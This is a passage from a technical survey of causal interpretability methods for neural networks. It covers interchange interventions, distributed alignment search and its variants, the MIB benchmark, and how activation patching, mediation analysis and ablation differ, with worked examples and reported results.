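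Suppose one location L₁ holds x + y and another, L₂, holds z, but the output also depends on the original inputs:

output = L₁ + L₂ + (L₁ − x − y)(L₂ − z).

On an ordinary run, both brackets are zero and the network adds correctly. Swapping only L₁ leaves the second bracket at zero, and swapping only L₂ leaves the first at zero, so every single-source test succeeds. In the two-source test, the product is (9 − 3)(9 − 3) = 36, and the network outputs 54 instead of 18. Geiger and colleagues test the two variables one at a time in their informal argument for their adding network, so they would miss a failure like this.

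In the pair-comparison network, two-source swaps add nothing to one-source swaps, because everything after the first hidden layer depends only on h₁ to h₄, and the base already supplies every possible value of the variable we leave unchanged. They also make exhaustive testing take longer. The larger version of the network, with three shapes, has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 with two. Geiger and colleagues provide code that confirms the abstraction on this network, but a language model has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively.

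### Entailment and negation in BERT

In their 2020 study, Geiger, Richardson and Potts applied interchange interventions to BERT, an early Google transformer that reads a whole text at once, to test whether it had learned how negation affects entailment. If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so if the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers.

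The MoNLI dataset contains 2,678 pairs of sentences. The sentences in a pair differ in one noun, which is more general in one sentence than in the other, and the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second. In 1,202 of the pairs, the noun falls under a "not". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two nouns. The algorithm reverses this relation if there is a "not" and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

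After training on a general dataset, BERT was right on 94.4% of the pairs without "not", but only 2.2% of the pairs with it. It had evidently learned to treat negated sentences like any others. After some further training on negated pairs, it was right on 90.0% of negated pairs whose nouns had not appeared in that training.

Geiger and colleagues then looked for the noun relation in 36 hidden states of this further-trained model, taken from 12 layers at three positions: the two nouns and a marker at the start of the input. A linear probe could read the relation accurately from 34 of them. To find out whether BERT used it, they swapped hidden states between examples. Suppose "not trees" entails "not elms" in the base example, and the source example has "pugs" followed by the broader noun "dogs". Moving the source's noun relation into the base should change the answer from "entailment" to "neutral".

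Testing every pair of examples at all 36 locations would have taken almost 300 million swaps. The researchers instead tried a random sample at each location and chose the most promising location, which was in the third layer at the noun in the second sentence. They then ran about 7 million swaps there, one for each ordered pair of examples.

They searched for sets of examples within which every swap agreed with the algorithm, instead of averaging the results. They drew a graph with the examples as points and connected two points if the swaps between them agreed with the algorithm in both directions. The sets they wanted were cliques, which are sets of points that are all connected to each other. The four cliques they found contained 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

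Here too, a swap that does nothing could look successful, because it would agree with the algorithm on any set of correctly answered examples with the same noun relation. Such a set could contain 1,339 examples, which is half the dataset. Geiger and colleagues therefore accepted only cliques that contained both relations, so that some swaps had to change the answer. They also calculated that, if swaps made the answers random, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸.

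Chance does not explain cliques of this size, but the four together cover only 9% of the dataset. The largest contains 13 of the 69 more specific nouns. The algorithm seems to describe how BERT treats certain families of words, and the study claims only a partial match. Larger cliques may exist, since the search was not exhaustive and covered only one location in full.

### Sentences with several quantifiers

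The 2021 study used a harder dataset, MQNLI, with sentences that combine quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm finds the relation between matching words, then between the phrases that contain them, and finally between the whole sentences. Geiger and colleagues tested the intermediate relations one at a time. For the object phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", they hypothesized that the network computes how the two phrases are related and uses the result in its answer.

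BERT answered 88.5% of the test examples correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word. The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran all one million ordered pairs at each location they considered. They again looked for the largest clique, requiring it to include at least one pair for which the algorithm predicted a changed answer.

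For almost every intermediate relation, BERT had cliques that made up a substantial share of the 1,000 examples. The LSTM's cliques were much smaller. The best match for the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's object adjective. Probes could decode the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location examined, but swaps worked well at only a few.

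Two details weaken the result. Requiring only one predicted change is a weak test for a clique of hundreds of examples, because most of its members could share the same relation and give the right answer whatever the swap did. BERT was also trained on labels for the intermediate relations, and without them its test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The experiment is therefore evidence that BERT uses relations it was taught, not that it learned the algorithm from answers alone. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes BERT as representing the phrase relations only partially, and proposes using interchange interventions during training to teach it the rest.

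### Finding the inputs on which an explanation holds

Researchers now usually report IIA instead of the largest clique. IIA needs only a sample of pairs, but an IIA of 78% could mean that every kind of input fails occasionally or that one kind fails nearly always. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, return to the graph to distinguish these cases. Their method has four steps:

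1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap reflects a problem with the explanation and not with the network's performance.
2. Find a candidate location for the variable.
3. Swap states between all pairs of sampled inputs, and look for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs work in both directions.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

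Li and colleagues tried the method on a small version of GPT-2 that they had trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C each compare two of six input tokens. It was right 99.7% of the time. They deliberately started with the crude hypothesis that one hidden state held the final answer, and chose a location where the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 78%.

A location that holds only C would score about the same. If C is true in the source, which happens half the time, the answer after the swap is true under either hypothesis. If C is false in the source, the two hypotheses agree whenever base and source have the same value of "A and B", which happens in 10 of 16 cases. The expected IIA is therefore 81%. This is higher than the 53% expected with no swap, so a researcher looking only at the average might well have concluded that the location holds a noisy version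 of the answer.

The graph separated inputs for which "A and B" is false from inputs for which it is true. When it is false, the answer is C. Li and colleagues therefore added "A and B" to the algorithm as a variable and found a location where its IIA was nearly perfect. They then applied the method to an earlier, weaker match for "A and B", and the resulting split identified A as one of its components. They recovered the whole formula step by step in this way.

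Li and colleagues report high agreement within both groups, but the evidence is weaker for the group in which "A and B" is true. The answer is true for every input in that group, so every swap within it should leave the answer unchanged, and a swap that does nothing would score 100%. The 2020 and 2021 studies guarded against this by requiring a predicted change, while this method connects any two inputs whose swaps succeed.

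The same problem affects their test on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They tried to isolate the part of a hidden state that encodes which language people speak in a city, without disturbing other facts such as its time zone. On new examples, the IIA was only 14.3%. The graph contained one group of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping one English-speaking city for another should not change the language, so the high scores do not show that the hidden state encodes language. The split does show that the failures came from swaps between languages.

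A test on Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct gives better evidence. Each prompt contains ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis is that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement. If so, swapping internal states between prompts that ask about different positions should change the answer. The swap worked in both directions for only 24% of all pairs. Position explained the answers well when the question was about one of the first three statements or the last one, but poorly for the six in between.

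Narrowing an explanation after seeing where it fails is risky, because almost any hypothesis holds for some selection of inputs. The classifier guards against this by choosing the inputs before anyone runs the swaps. On new prompts, a classifier that used only the statement's position picked inputs with an IIA of 90%. Another, which used features from a sparse autoencoder, picked inputs with an IIA of 98%. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a hidden state into many components, of which few are active at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to supply the task and a first hypothesis, and that they mostly tested one variable at a time.

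### How precise a measured agreement is

Even when researchers have chosen the right inputs, they can test only a sample of the possible swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the measured score as an estimate of an average over all of them, and calculates how far off it could be. Before testing, the researcher must state which inputs and interventions the average covers and how likely each is. For n independent tests with scores between 0 and 1, the estimate differs from the true average by at most

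√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 1,000 swaps give a margin of 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

The tests have to be independent. The million swaps in the 2021 study reused the same 1,000 examples, so they provide much less information than swaps between a million pairs with no examples in common would.

This formula also assumes that the researcher fixed n in advance. Someone who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good will overstate it. Asiaee therefore also gives wider margins that remain valid however often the researcher checks. After 1,000 swaps, the simplest of these is 9.5 points instead of 4.3.

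A betting argument narrows the range of plausible values for the true average score. For each possible value m, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets before every test on whether the score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The researcher can therefore discard every value of m for which the gambler reaches $20. When nearly all swaps succeed, wrong values are discarded quickly. In Asiaee's experiments, this reduced the amount of testing needed to certify a claim by a factor of 10 to 30.

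Researchers may also want to concentrate their tests on interventions that have already caused failures, but this would normally lower the score. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the results. If a type of intervention makes up 10% of the stated population but 40% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of one quarter. A fixed share of the tests comes from the stated population, which prevents any weight from becoming too large.

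Asiaee tried the method on simplified models of networks that recognise handwritten digits, and on proposed mechanisms by which GPT-2 Small works out who receives something in a sentence. The method certified some high scores and showed that some apparent differences between interpretability methods lacked statistical support.

The scores also depended on the choice of interventions. If each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped, most of the base's state survives, while a 50% chance makes the test much harder. A certified score applies only to the mixture the researcher specified, and certification doesn't correct a poor choice of pairs. For example, if a variable is 1 on a tenth of inputs, enough random tests could certify an IIA of very nearly 82% for a swap that has no effect.

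## Finding variables spread across many neurons

An interchange intervention can only test a location that someone has proposed, and in a trained network, neurons rarely represent just one variable. The two-neuron model with coordinates tilted by 20 degrees shows what happens when a researcher tests neurons one at a time. The model outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Suppose we assume neuron n₁ holds the copy of x₁ and swap its value for all 16 ordered pairs of inputs. The network's output matches the algorithm's on 13 pairs, but it would match on 12 even if the swap did nothing. The algorithm outputs 1 after four of the swaps, while the network outputs 1 after only one of those four, where base and source are both (1, 1) and the swap changes nothing. If we undo the tilt and swap the first of the new coordinates instead, the outputs match on all 16 pairs.

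A researcher who saw only the 13 might wrongly conclude that the model keeps no separate copy of x₁. Trying groups of neurons doesn't help in this model, and larger models have too many groups to try. With two variables, each neuron can belong to one, the other or neither. A layer of 16 neurons therefore allows 3¹⁶ (about 43 million) assignments, and a hidden state in a language model can have 4,096 numbers.

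*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to solve both problems. DAS looks for directions in the hidden state instead of groups of neurons. It finds them by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, which reduces error step by step.

### Learning a rotation

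DAS works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and store the two hidden states, h_b and h_s.
3. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix R, which re-describes them in new coordinates without changing any lengths or angles.
4. Overwrite the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the source.
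5. Rotate the result back into neuron values and let the later layers finish the run on the base.
6. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjust R so that the network gives that output a higher probability.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat over many pairs of inputs, starting from a random R. If R_k stands for the first k rows of R, then steps 3 to 5 amount to

h′ = h_b + R_kᵀ R_k (h_s − h_b).

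The product R_k(h_s − h_b) is the difference between the two states along the k chosen directions, and R_kᵀ converts this difference back into neuron values. In the tilted model, one direction is enough. With R₁ = (0.94, −0.34), the formula gives the same intervention that set the model's copy of x₁.

The training loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the algorithm's:

L(R) = −Σ log p(y | b, h ← h′).

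The sum runs over pairs of base and source, y is the algorithm's output after the swap, and p is the probability the network gives y when it runs on b with h′ in place of its own hidden state. For the base 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47, swapping the carry should give 32. The pair adds 2.3 to the loss if the network gives 32 a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

Training changes only R and leaves the network frozen, because adjusting the network's weights could create the variable that the researcher is trying to find. The researcher has to supply the algorithm, the pairs of inputs, the layer, the position and k. DAS can therefore locate only variables that the researcher has already proposed. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates, and each block can come from a different source.

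DAS finds a subspace. The individual directions it learns to span that subspace have no meaning of their own, because rotating the k directions among themselves leaves R_kᵀR_k, and therefore the swap, unchanged. Geiger and colleagues note that the method would also work with invertible, differentiable non-linear maps, but these are harder to implement efficiently and make it less clear what a good score shows.

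### A stored comparison and a stored pair of words

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the pair-comparison task, this time with trained networks. The networks represented each object as a random vector and answered correctly even for objects not seen in training. The table gives the IIA in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, for three algorithms that all solve the task. The last two rows give the best scores for neuron-aligned methods.

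| Method | Compares both pairs | Compares only the first pair | Stores the first object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 1 dimension per variable | 88% | 85% | 51% |
| DAS, 2 dimensions per variable | 97% | 85% | 50% |
| DAS, 8 dimensions per variable | 100% | 90% | 52% |
| Search over groups of neurons | 60% | 64% | 50% |
| Neuron-aligned match closest to DAS | 73% | 60% | 46% |

Chance would give a score near 50%. The expected algorithm, which compares both pairs, fits best, and two directions per variable are almost enough. With eight dimensions, the algorithm's IIA drops to 57% in the second layer and 50% in the third, presumably because the network has already combined the two comparisons.

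The search over neurons tried only windows of neighbouring neurons, and it missed at least one better alignment. Its best result was 60%, while the neuron-aligned match closest to the DAS solution scored 73%. The DAS scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training data. Even so, the gap between 73% and DAS's 100% is large for a layer of only 16 neurons.

A subspace that stored both objects of a pair, rather than whether they match, would also get a perfect score, because the objects affect the answer in this task only through the comparison. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues trained another rotation inside the subspace they had found and tried to isolate the first object. The IIA stayed at about 50%, so the subspace seems to hold the result of the comparison, not the objects.

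The same check gave the opposite result for BERT. Geiger and colleagues returned to the entailment task with negated sentences, where the 2020 search had matched the algorithm on only part of the dataset. With 256 dimensions per variable in the ninth layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that records whether there is a negation and whether one word entails the other. The best neuron-aligned match scored 51%. But a further rotation split the apparent entailment relation into separate representations of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. This suggests that the subspace held the two words, and later layers could still have computed the relation between them.

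So an IIA of 100% does not show that the network has already computed the variable at the location tested. A carry is easier to distinguish from the digits that determine it, because those digits also affect the last digit of the answer. Copying only the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 would give 32, whereas copying both units digits would give 37.

### Learning the size and the position

The choice of k can be expensive. With a hidden state of 1,024 numbers, a thorough search would train a separate rotation for every k from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, propose Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate i gets a weight

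m_i = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The weight m_i is close to 1 for coordinates between the boundaries b₁ and b₂ and close to 0 for those outside. The swap sets each coordinate to (1 − m_i) times the base's value plus m_i times the source's. Because the weights vary smoothly, gradient descent can move the boundaries.

The number β controls how blurred the boundaries are. If the boundaries are at 0 and 100 and β is 10, coordinate 90 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 110 has a weight of 0.27. If β is 1, these weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. Wu and colleagues lower β during training and round all weights to 0 or 1 for the final test.

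Researchers applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, on a task that asks whether a price falls within a given range. Where they found an alignment, each variable needed only 5–10% of the hidden state, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions. Elsewhere, the boundaries shrank until no dimensions were left to swap. The researchers still had to train a separate alignment for each position in each of the seven layers they examined.

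Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, automate the choice of position within a fixed layer. They train a second transformer, a hypernetwork, that reads a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and has access to the hidden states of the model under study on both prompts. For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it selects the last piece of "Vienna" and the token "Paris". It also produces a vector v, which adapts a shared set of directions R′ to the concept:

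R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ / vᵀv).

The expression in brackets is a reflection, so it keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular. A single hypernetwork can therefore provide a different subspace for each description. During training, the hypernetwork may spread the swap over several token pairs, but for the test Sun and colleagues force it to match tokens one to one.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS with Llama3-8B on RAVEL, a dataset for testing how well methods separate an entity's attributes. Suppose the base prompt asks for Albert Einstein's field of study and the source prompt mentions Marie Curie. Swapping the field should change the answer from physics to chemistry, but swapping the year of birth should leave it as physics. The RAVEL score averages the success rates on these two kinds of swap, so a method that changes every answer scores no higher than one that changes none. HyperDAS scored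 higher than previous methods, and higher still when they trained a separate hypernetwork for each type of entity.

A hypernetwork that knows both the target attribute and the question in the base prompt could do well on RAVEL without isolating any attribute, by learning to swap only when the question is about that attribute. Sun and colleagues mask the base prompt to prevent such shortcuts, and warn that powerful methods may inject new information into a model instead of revealing what is already there.

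### Why a trained intervention needs new inputs

Plain DAS can also overfit its training data. A full rotation of Alpaca's hidden state has 16.8 million entries, so gradient descent may find directions that happen to shift the answers correctly on the training pairs, even if the network never uses them as a variable.

To measure this danger, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that answered the pair-comparison task at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but the IIA increased as they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviours from random structure. However, the results from the larger networks suggest that with enough neurons, DAS could partly control the answers of a network that could not do the task.

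Wu and colleagues repeated the check with an untrained copy of LLaMA-7B, the model Alpaca was made from. Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69%, although always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. It could also find directions that made the network answer "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". But the IIA dropped to 0% when they changed the prompts or applied the rotation to another untrained copy. In Alpaca itself, a rotation trained on one price range reached 95% on another.

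Testing R on new pairs of inputs from the same template shows whether it has overfitted its training pairs, but R may still depend on the template. A stricter test keeps R fixed and changes the wording, the values or the form of the answer. Researchers also need to choose the layer, the position and k using data outside the final test. Otherwise, they report the highest of many scores, some of which will be high by luck.

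### Scores on a shared benchmark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares DAS with other methods on fixed pairs of inputs. The five tasks in its track for causal variables are two-digit sums, the RAVEL questions about cities, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, multiple-choice science questions, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, although most tasks use only one or two of them. Mueller and colleagues leave out inputs that the model answers incorrectly.

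For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base has options labeled X, C, P and A, with the second correct, and the source has options labeled K, B, Q and D, with the fourth correct. Replacing the base's position with the source's should change the base's answer from C to A, and replacing its letter with the source's should change the answer to D.

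The simplest method swaps the whole hidden state. Three others each learn which parts of it to swap. One chooses among neurons, another among principal components (the directions along which hidden states vary most), and the third among the features of a sparse autoencoder. DAS instead learns the directions themselves. The table gives each method's IIA for Llama-3.1 8B as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Mueller and colleagues revised some scores after publishing the benchmark. For colour questions, and for swapping the whole state in the carry test, the table uses the revised scores reprinted in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026).

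| Variable | Whole state | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, colour questions | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Position, science questions | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
| Letter, science questions | 68 (100) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 88 (99) |
| Carry | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |
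| Continent of a city | 52 (61) | 64 (69) | 65 (78) | 64 (73) | 69 (77) |
| Country of a city | 48 (53) | 52 (61) | 51 (57) | 51 (55) | 54 (61) |
| Language of a city | 48 (58) | 57 (59) | 49 (53) | 48 (53) | 60 (66) |

DAS has the highest average in every row, but not always the best single layer. Mueller and colleagues do not find its lead surprising, because it is the only method that uses the algorithm's predictions to build its directions. The others only select from existing directions or features. Sparse autoencoder features, which are meant to correspond to meaningful concepts, do no better overall than plain neurons.

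The scores also need different baselines. Any method can transfer the letter late in the network, where the last hidden state mainly has to encode the answer, so a score of 100% there is unimpressive. For the cities, half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so swaps that did nothing would still score at least 50%. The average for the country is barely better, at 54%.

The carry has a lower baseline. A swap that does nothing scores about 25%, because half of the test pairs are random and about half of these have the same carry. Muratore and Mathis measured 26% for a random subspace. DAS reaches 65% in the best layer of Llama-3.1, well above this baseline but far from a full match. In Gemma-2 it reaches 35%, which Mueller and colleagues regard as chance. They suspect that the models differ because Llama-3.1 represents a multi-digit number as a single token, while Gemma-2 uses one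 token per digit.

Even the 65% may overstate the evidence for a carry. The other half of the test uses chosen pairs, such as 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the source. Removing the carry from the base changes its answer from 92 to 82, but 82 is also the source's answer. A subspace that transferred the source's whole answer would therefore pass on this pair and would fail only on the random pairs. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the models may not use a carry at all, or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate.

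The Mary and John task tests whether four attention heads in GPT-2 Small keep the repeated name separate from its position in the sentence. The score is the squared error in predicting how strongly the model prefers one name over the other, so lower is better. DAS scored 1.93 for the position and 2.19 for the name, while swapping whole heads scored 2.26 and 2.67. Selected principal components scored nearly the same as DAS, at 2.00 and 2.18.

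Small differences between methods may mean little. The colour questions have only 110 training examples and 50 in each test set. In one of Muratore and Mathis's tests on them, a single pair counted for 0.8 percentage points, which implies about 125 pairs. Even if these were independent, Asiaee's formula would give a margin of 12 points around each score. Comparing two methods on the same pairs is more precise, but a difference of one or two points would still be weak evidence that one method is better.

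Others can submit methods to a public leaderboard, which tests them on private data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. Only one team entered the track for causal variables. Its two methods improved significantly on earlier scores by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections of the hidden state. When Muratore and Mathis checked the leaderboard in 2026, it still had no entry for arithmetic.

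### Matching effects before learning a subspace

DAS must train a new rotation at every site a researcher considers. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) first look for promising sites by comparing the effects of swaps. They run the same pairs of inputs through the algorithm and the network, and record how the output changes when they swap each variable in the algorithm or each candidate site in the network. A site can be anything from a single neuron to a whole hidden state.

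Suppose swapping a variable in the algorithm changes the probability of "yes" by 1, 0 and −1 on three pairs. If swapping one site changes it by 0.9, 0 and −0.8, the squared distance between the two lists is 0.05. If swapping another site changes it by 0, 0.7 and 0, the squared distance is 2.49, so the first site is a much better match.

Chang and colleagues match all variables and sites together by optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. If u_i lists the effects of variable i and v_j those of site j, they look for non-negative weights Π_ij that minimize

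Σ_ij Π_ij ‖u_i − v_j‖².

In the basic version, each of the m variables has a total weight of 1/m to distribute across the n sites, and each site must receive a total of 1/n. An additional term smooths the weights and makes them faster to compute. When many sites are likely to be irrelevant, Chang and colleagues relax the 1/n requirement so that an irrelevant site can receive almost nothing.

Chang and colleagues then take the K sites with the largest weights for a variable and swap them together, scaled by a strength λ. The weights of the chosen sites add up to 1, so with four equally weighted, non-overlapping sites, a strength of 1 moves each only a quarter of the way to its source value, and a full swap needs a strength of 4. They choose K and λ on a calibration set and measure the final IIA on a third set of pairs. They can also search in stages, first finding a layer or token and then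 looking for smaller sites inside it.

On colour questions with Gemma-2-2B, swapping principal components chosen in this way came within 3.5 percentage points of a full DAS search, without any gradient descent. Using PLOT to decide where to run DAS gave similar accuracy to the full search in about a twentieth of the time. For a small recurrent network adding four-bit binary numbers, it was about 3.6 times as fast. Matching only finds candidates, because two sites can have similar effects on the sampled pairs for different reasons. The evidence for a variable still comes from the swaps on the final test set.

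### Specifying answers instead of an algorithm

DAS normally gets its training answers by running the algorithm, but the loss and IIA use only the algorithm's output after the swap. Muratore and Mathis therefore ask the researcher only for a list of possible answers to each prompt, one for each value of the variable, and a rule for which answer a swap should produce. For a multiple-choice question, the list contains the four labels in order, and the rule picks the base's label at the position of the source's answer, so the researcher doesn't have to specify how the model finds the right option.

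The target probabilities come from the network's own output. Suppose it gives the second label a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three 0.05. Dividing these by their total, 0.85, gives 0.82 and 0.06. After a swap from this prompt into a base prompt, the network should give the base's second label a probability of 0.82 and each of the base's other labels 0.06. Muratore and Mathis pair prompts at random and train a subspace, much as in DAS, so that swapping it produces the target probabilities.

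In Llama-3.1, their method averaged 80% for the position in both kinds of multiple-choice question, where DAS averaged 77% and 74%, and 52% for the carry, where DAS averaged 54%. But their method had used more data and longer training, and the two did about equally well when these were the same. On the questions about cities, their method did worse than DAS. The benchmark's carefully chosen pairs made little difference. At one location in Gemma-2, training on them with the algorithm's answers as targets gave an IIA of 91.4%, and training on random pairs from a larger pool of prompts, with targets from the model, gave 90.8%.

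Taking targets from the model helps most when the model is wrong. On science questions, Muratore and Mathis tested swaps from 111 sources that Gemma-2 had answered incorrectly. With targets from the model, the swap produced the source's wrong answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% when they had trained the subspace on correct answers. This supports their method, because an interchange intervention is supposed to transfer what the network computed, including its mistakes.

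The method saves less work when the variable is a carry. The list for 17 + 25 must contain 42 and 32, so the researcher has to work out the sum with and without the carry. The list also doesn't guarantee that the subspace holds a carry. Muratore and Mathis trained a version that needs no source and changes the answer by adding a learned edit inside the subspace. In Gemma-2, this produced the requested sum 63.7% of the time, but copying the same part of the state from a real source succeeded only 50.8% of the time, about as often as chance. An edit that pushes the model towards 32 is therefore no evidence that the model normally uses a carry to add.

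Muratore and Mathis also tested whether their subspace for the position of the right option worked with labels it had not been trained on. It worked on every pair with lowercase letters. When only the source used digits as labels, the model's answer on the base still matched the source's position in at least 92% of cases. When only the base used digits, it matched less than half the time, although the model answers 95% of such questions correctly. A DAS subspace behaved the same way. Both subspaces carry the position, but when the labels are digits the model must also compute its answer in another way, which the original test pairs did not reveal.

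## What patching, mediation, ablation and scrubbing each show

An interchange intervention tests a proposed algorithm by checking whether each swap has the effect the algorithm predicts. Many experiments on language models have no such algorithm to test. Researchers change a component, such as an attention head (one of several units in a layer that bring in information from other positions), and measure how much the output changes. Asiaee distinguishes abstraction claims, which say that a simpler model responds to interventions as the network does, from component-effect claims, which say only that certain heads, neurons or connections support some behaviour.

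Two of these experiments can seem to contradict each other even in a tiny network. Imagine one that adds two-digit numbers and stores the carry twice, in components a and b. Each is 1 if there is a carry and 0 otherwise. A later stage computes the score

s = 6 · max(a, b) − 3

and adds 1 to the tens digit if s is positive. For 27 + 64, a and b are both 1, s is 3 and the answer is 91. For 21 + 64, both are 0, s is −3 and the answer is 85.

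If we copy a from the run on 27 + 64 into the run on 21 + 64, the maximum becomes 1 and the answer changes to 95. If we set a to 0 during 27 + 64, the answer stays 91, because b is still 1. So a is enough to produce a carry, but the network can do without it. We need both experiments to see this, because patching alone would suggest that a controls the carry, and ablation alone that it is irrelevant.

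### Copying a value, or a single connection

Activation patching copies a component's value from one run into another. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with subject-verb agreement. A researcher copies a value from a run on "The managers" into a run on "The manager" and measures how much the model shifts from "is" towards "are". The usual measure is the difference between the two words' logits, the scores the model converts into probabilities.

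Asiaee puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Let g be the score for the behaviour, and suppose we copy a value from a clean run into a run on an altered prompt. The recovery is

(g_patched − g_altered) / (g_clean − g_altered),

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 cut to 1. Copying a from 27 + 64 into 21 + 64 gives (3 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 1, a full recovery. Copying a from 21 + 64 into 27 + 64 gives (3 − 3) / (−3 − 3) = 0. The same component therefore gets the highest or the lowest possible score, depending on which sum supplies the value.

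On sentences like the one about Mary and John at the store, Asiaee measured an average recovery of 0.964 after restoring three of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, and 0.972 after restoring thirteen. The values of the three heads came from a clean run, so they already reflected whatever earlier heads had contributed to them. The small gain from restoring the other ten may therefore understate how much those heads contribute.

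A successful patch shows that putting a certain value in a certain place is enough to change the output while the rest of the base run stays unchanged. Geiger and colleagues propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms because they are the same operation. The conclusions a researcher can draw then depend on whether an algorithm predicted the results.

Path patching tests a connection between two components, a sender and a receiver. It takes two steps:

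1. Run the network on the base with the sender set to its value from the source. Hold any components that should not pass on the change at their base values, and record the receiver's value.
2. Run the network on the base again with the sender back to normal, and set only the receiver to the recorded value.

If the output changes, the sender's effect on the receiver is enough to change it. In simpler versions, the researcher holds nothing fixed in the first step, so the change may reach the receiver by several routes. Geiger and colleagues call the procedure a recursive interchange intervention, because the value the second step inserts comes from a run that already contained a swap.

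### How much of an effect passes through a component

Causal mediation analysis compares the effect that passes through a component with the total effect of changing the input. In 2020, Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias in language models. For example, if changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" makes the model favour "he" over "she" as the next word, the analysis measures how much of this shift passes through a given neuron.

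Write x for the first input, x′ for the second and Y for the score we measure. Let Z be the mediator, the component that may carry the effect, and let Y(x, Z(x′)) be the score when the network runs on x with Z set to its value on x′. Then:

Total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)

Natural direct effect = Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x)

Natural indirect effect = Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x).

In natural direct and indirect effects, "natural" means that the mediator always has a value it takes on x or x′. To measure the direct effect, we change the input but hold the mediator at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, we use activation patching to change only the mediator.

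Geiger and colleagues define the indirect effect differently, as Y(x′) − Y(x′, Z(x)), which equals the total effect minus the natural direct effect. The two definitions agree if the effects simply add up. They come apart in the invented network, with 21 + 64 as x, 27 + 64 as x′ and s as the score:

| Mediator | Total effect | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect | Total minus natural direct |
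|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| a and b together | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

By one definition, a alone carries the whole effect, and by the other it carries none. The definitions agree for a and b together. A researcher who reports an indirect effect therefore has to specify which run the measurement started from.

Geiger and colleagues express complete mediation as a test of a three-variable chain:

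input → mediator → output.

The test for complete mediation merges the chosen neurons into a mediator and drops all the other hidden neurons. If the simplified model needs no direct arrow from input to output, the mediator transmits the entire effect. Here a and b together pass this test. So would all the hidden states of one layer taken together, in any transformer, because everything the later layers receive comes through them. Complete mediation shows where the effect passes but not what the mediator's values represent, because the simplified model doesn't sort those values into "carry" and "no carry".

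### Removing a component, or a concept

An ablation replaces a component's value with one that should carry no information about the current input. Researchers use zero, the average over many inputs, or the value from another input (resampling). Causal tracing, a variant, adds random noise. The choice matters even for the invented network. If all pairs of units digits are equally likely, 45% of sums have a carry, so the average of a is 0.45.

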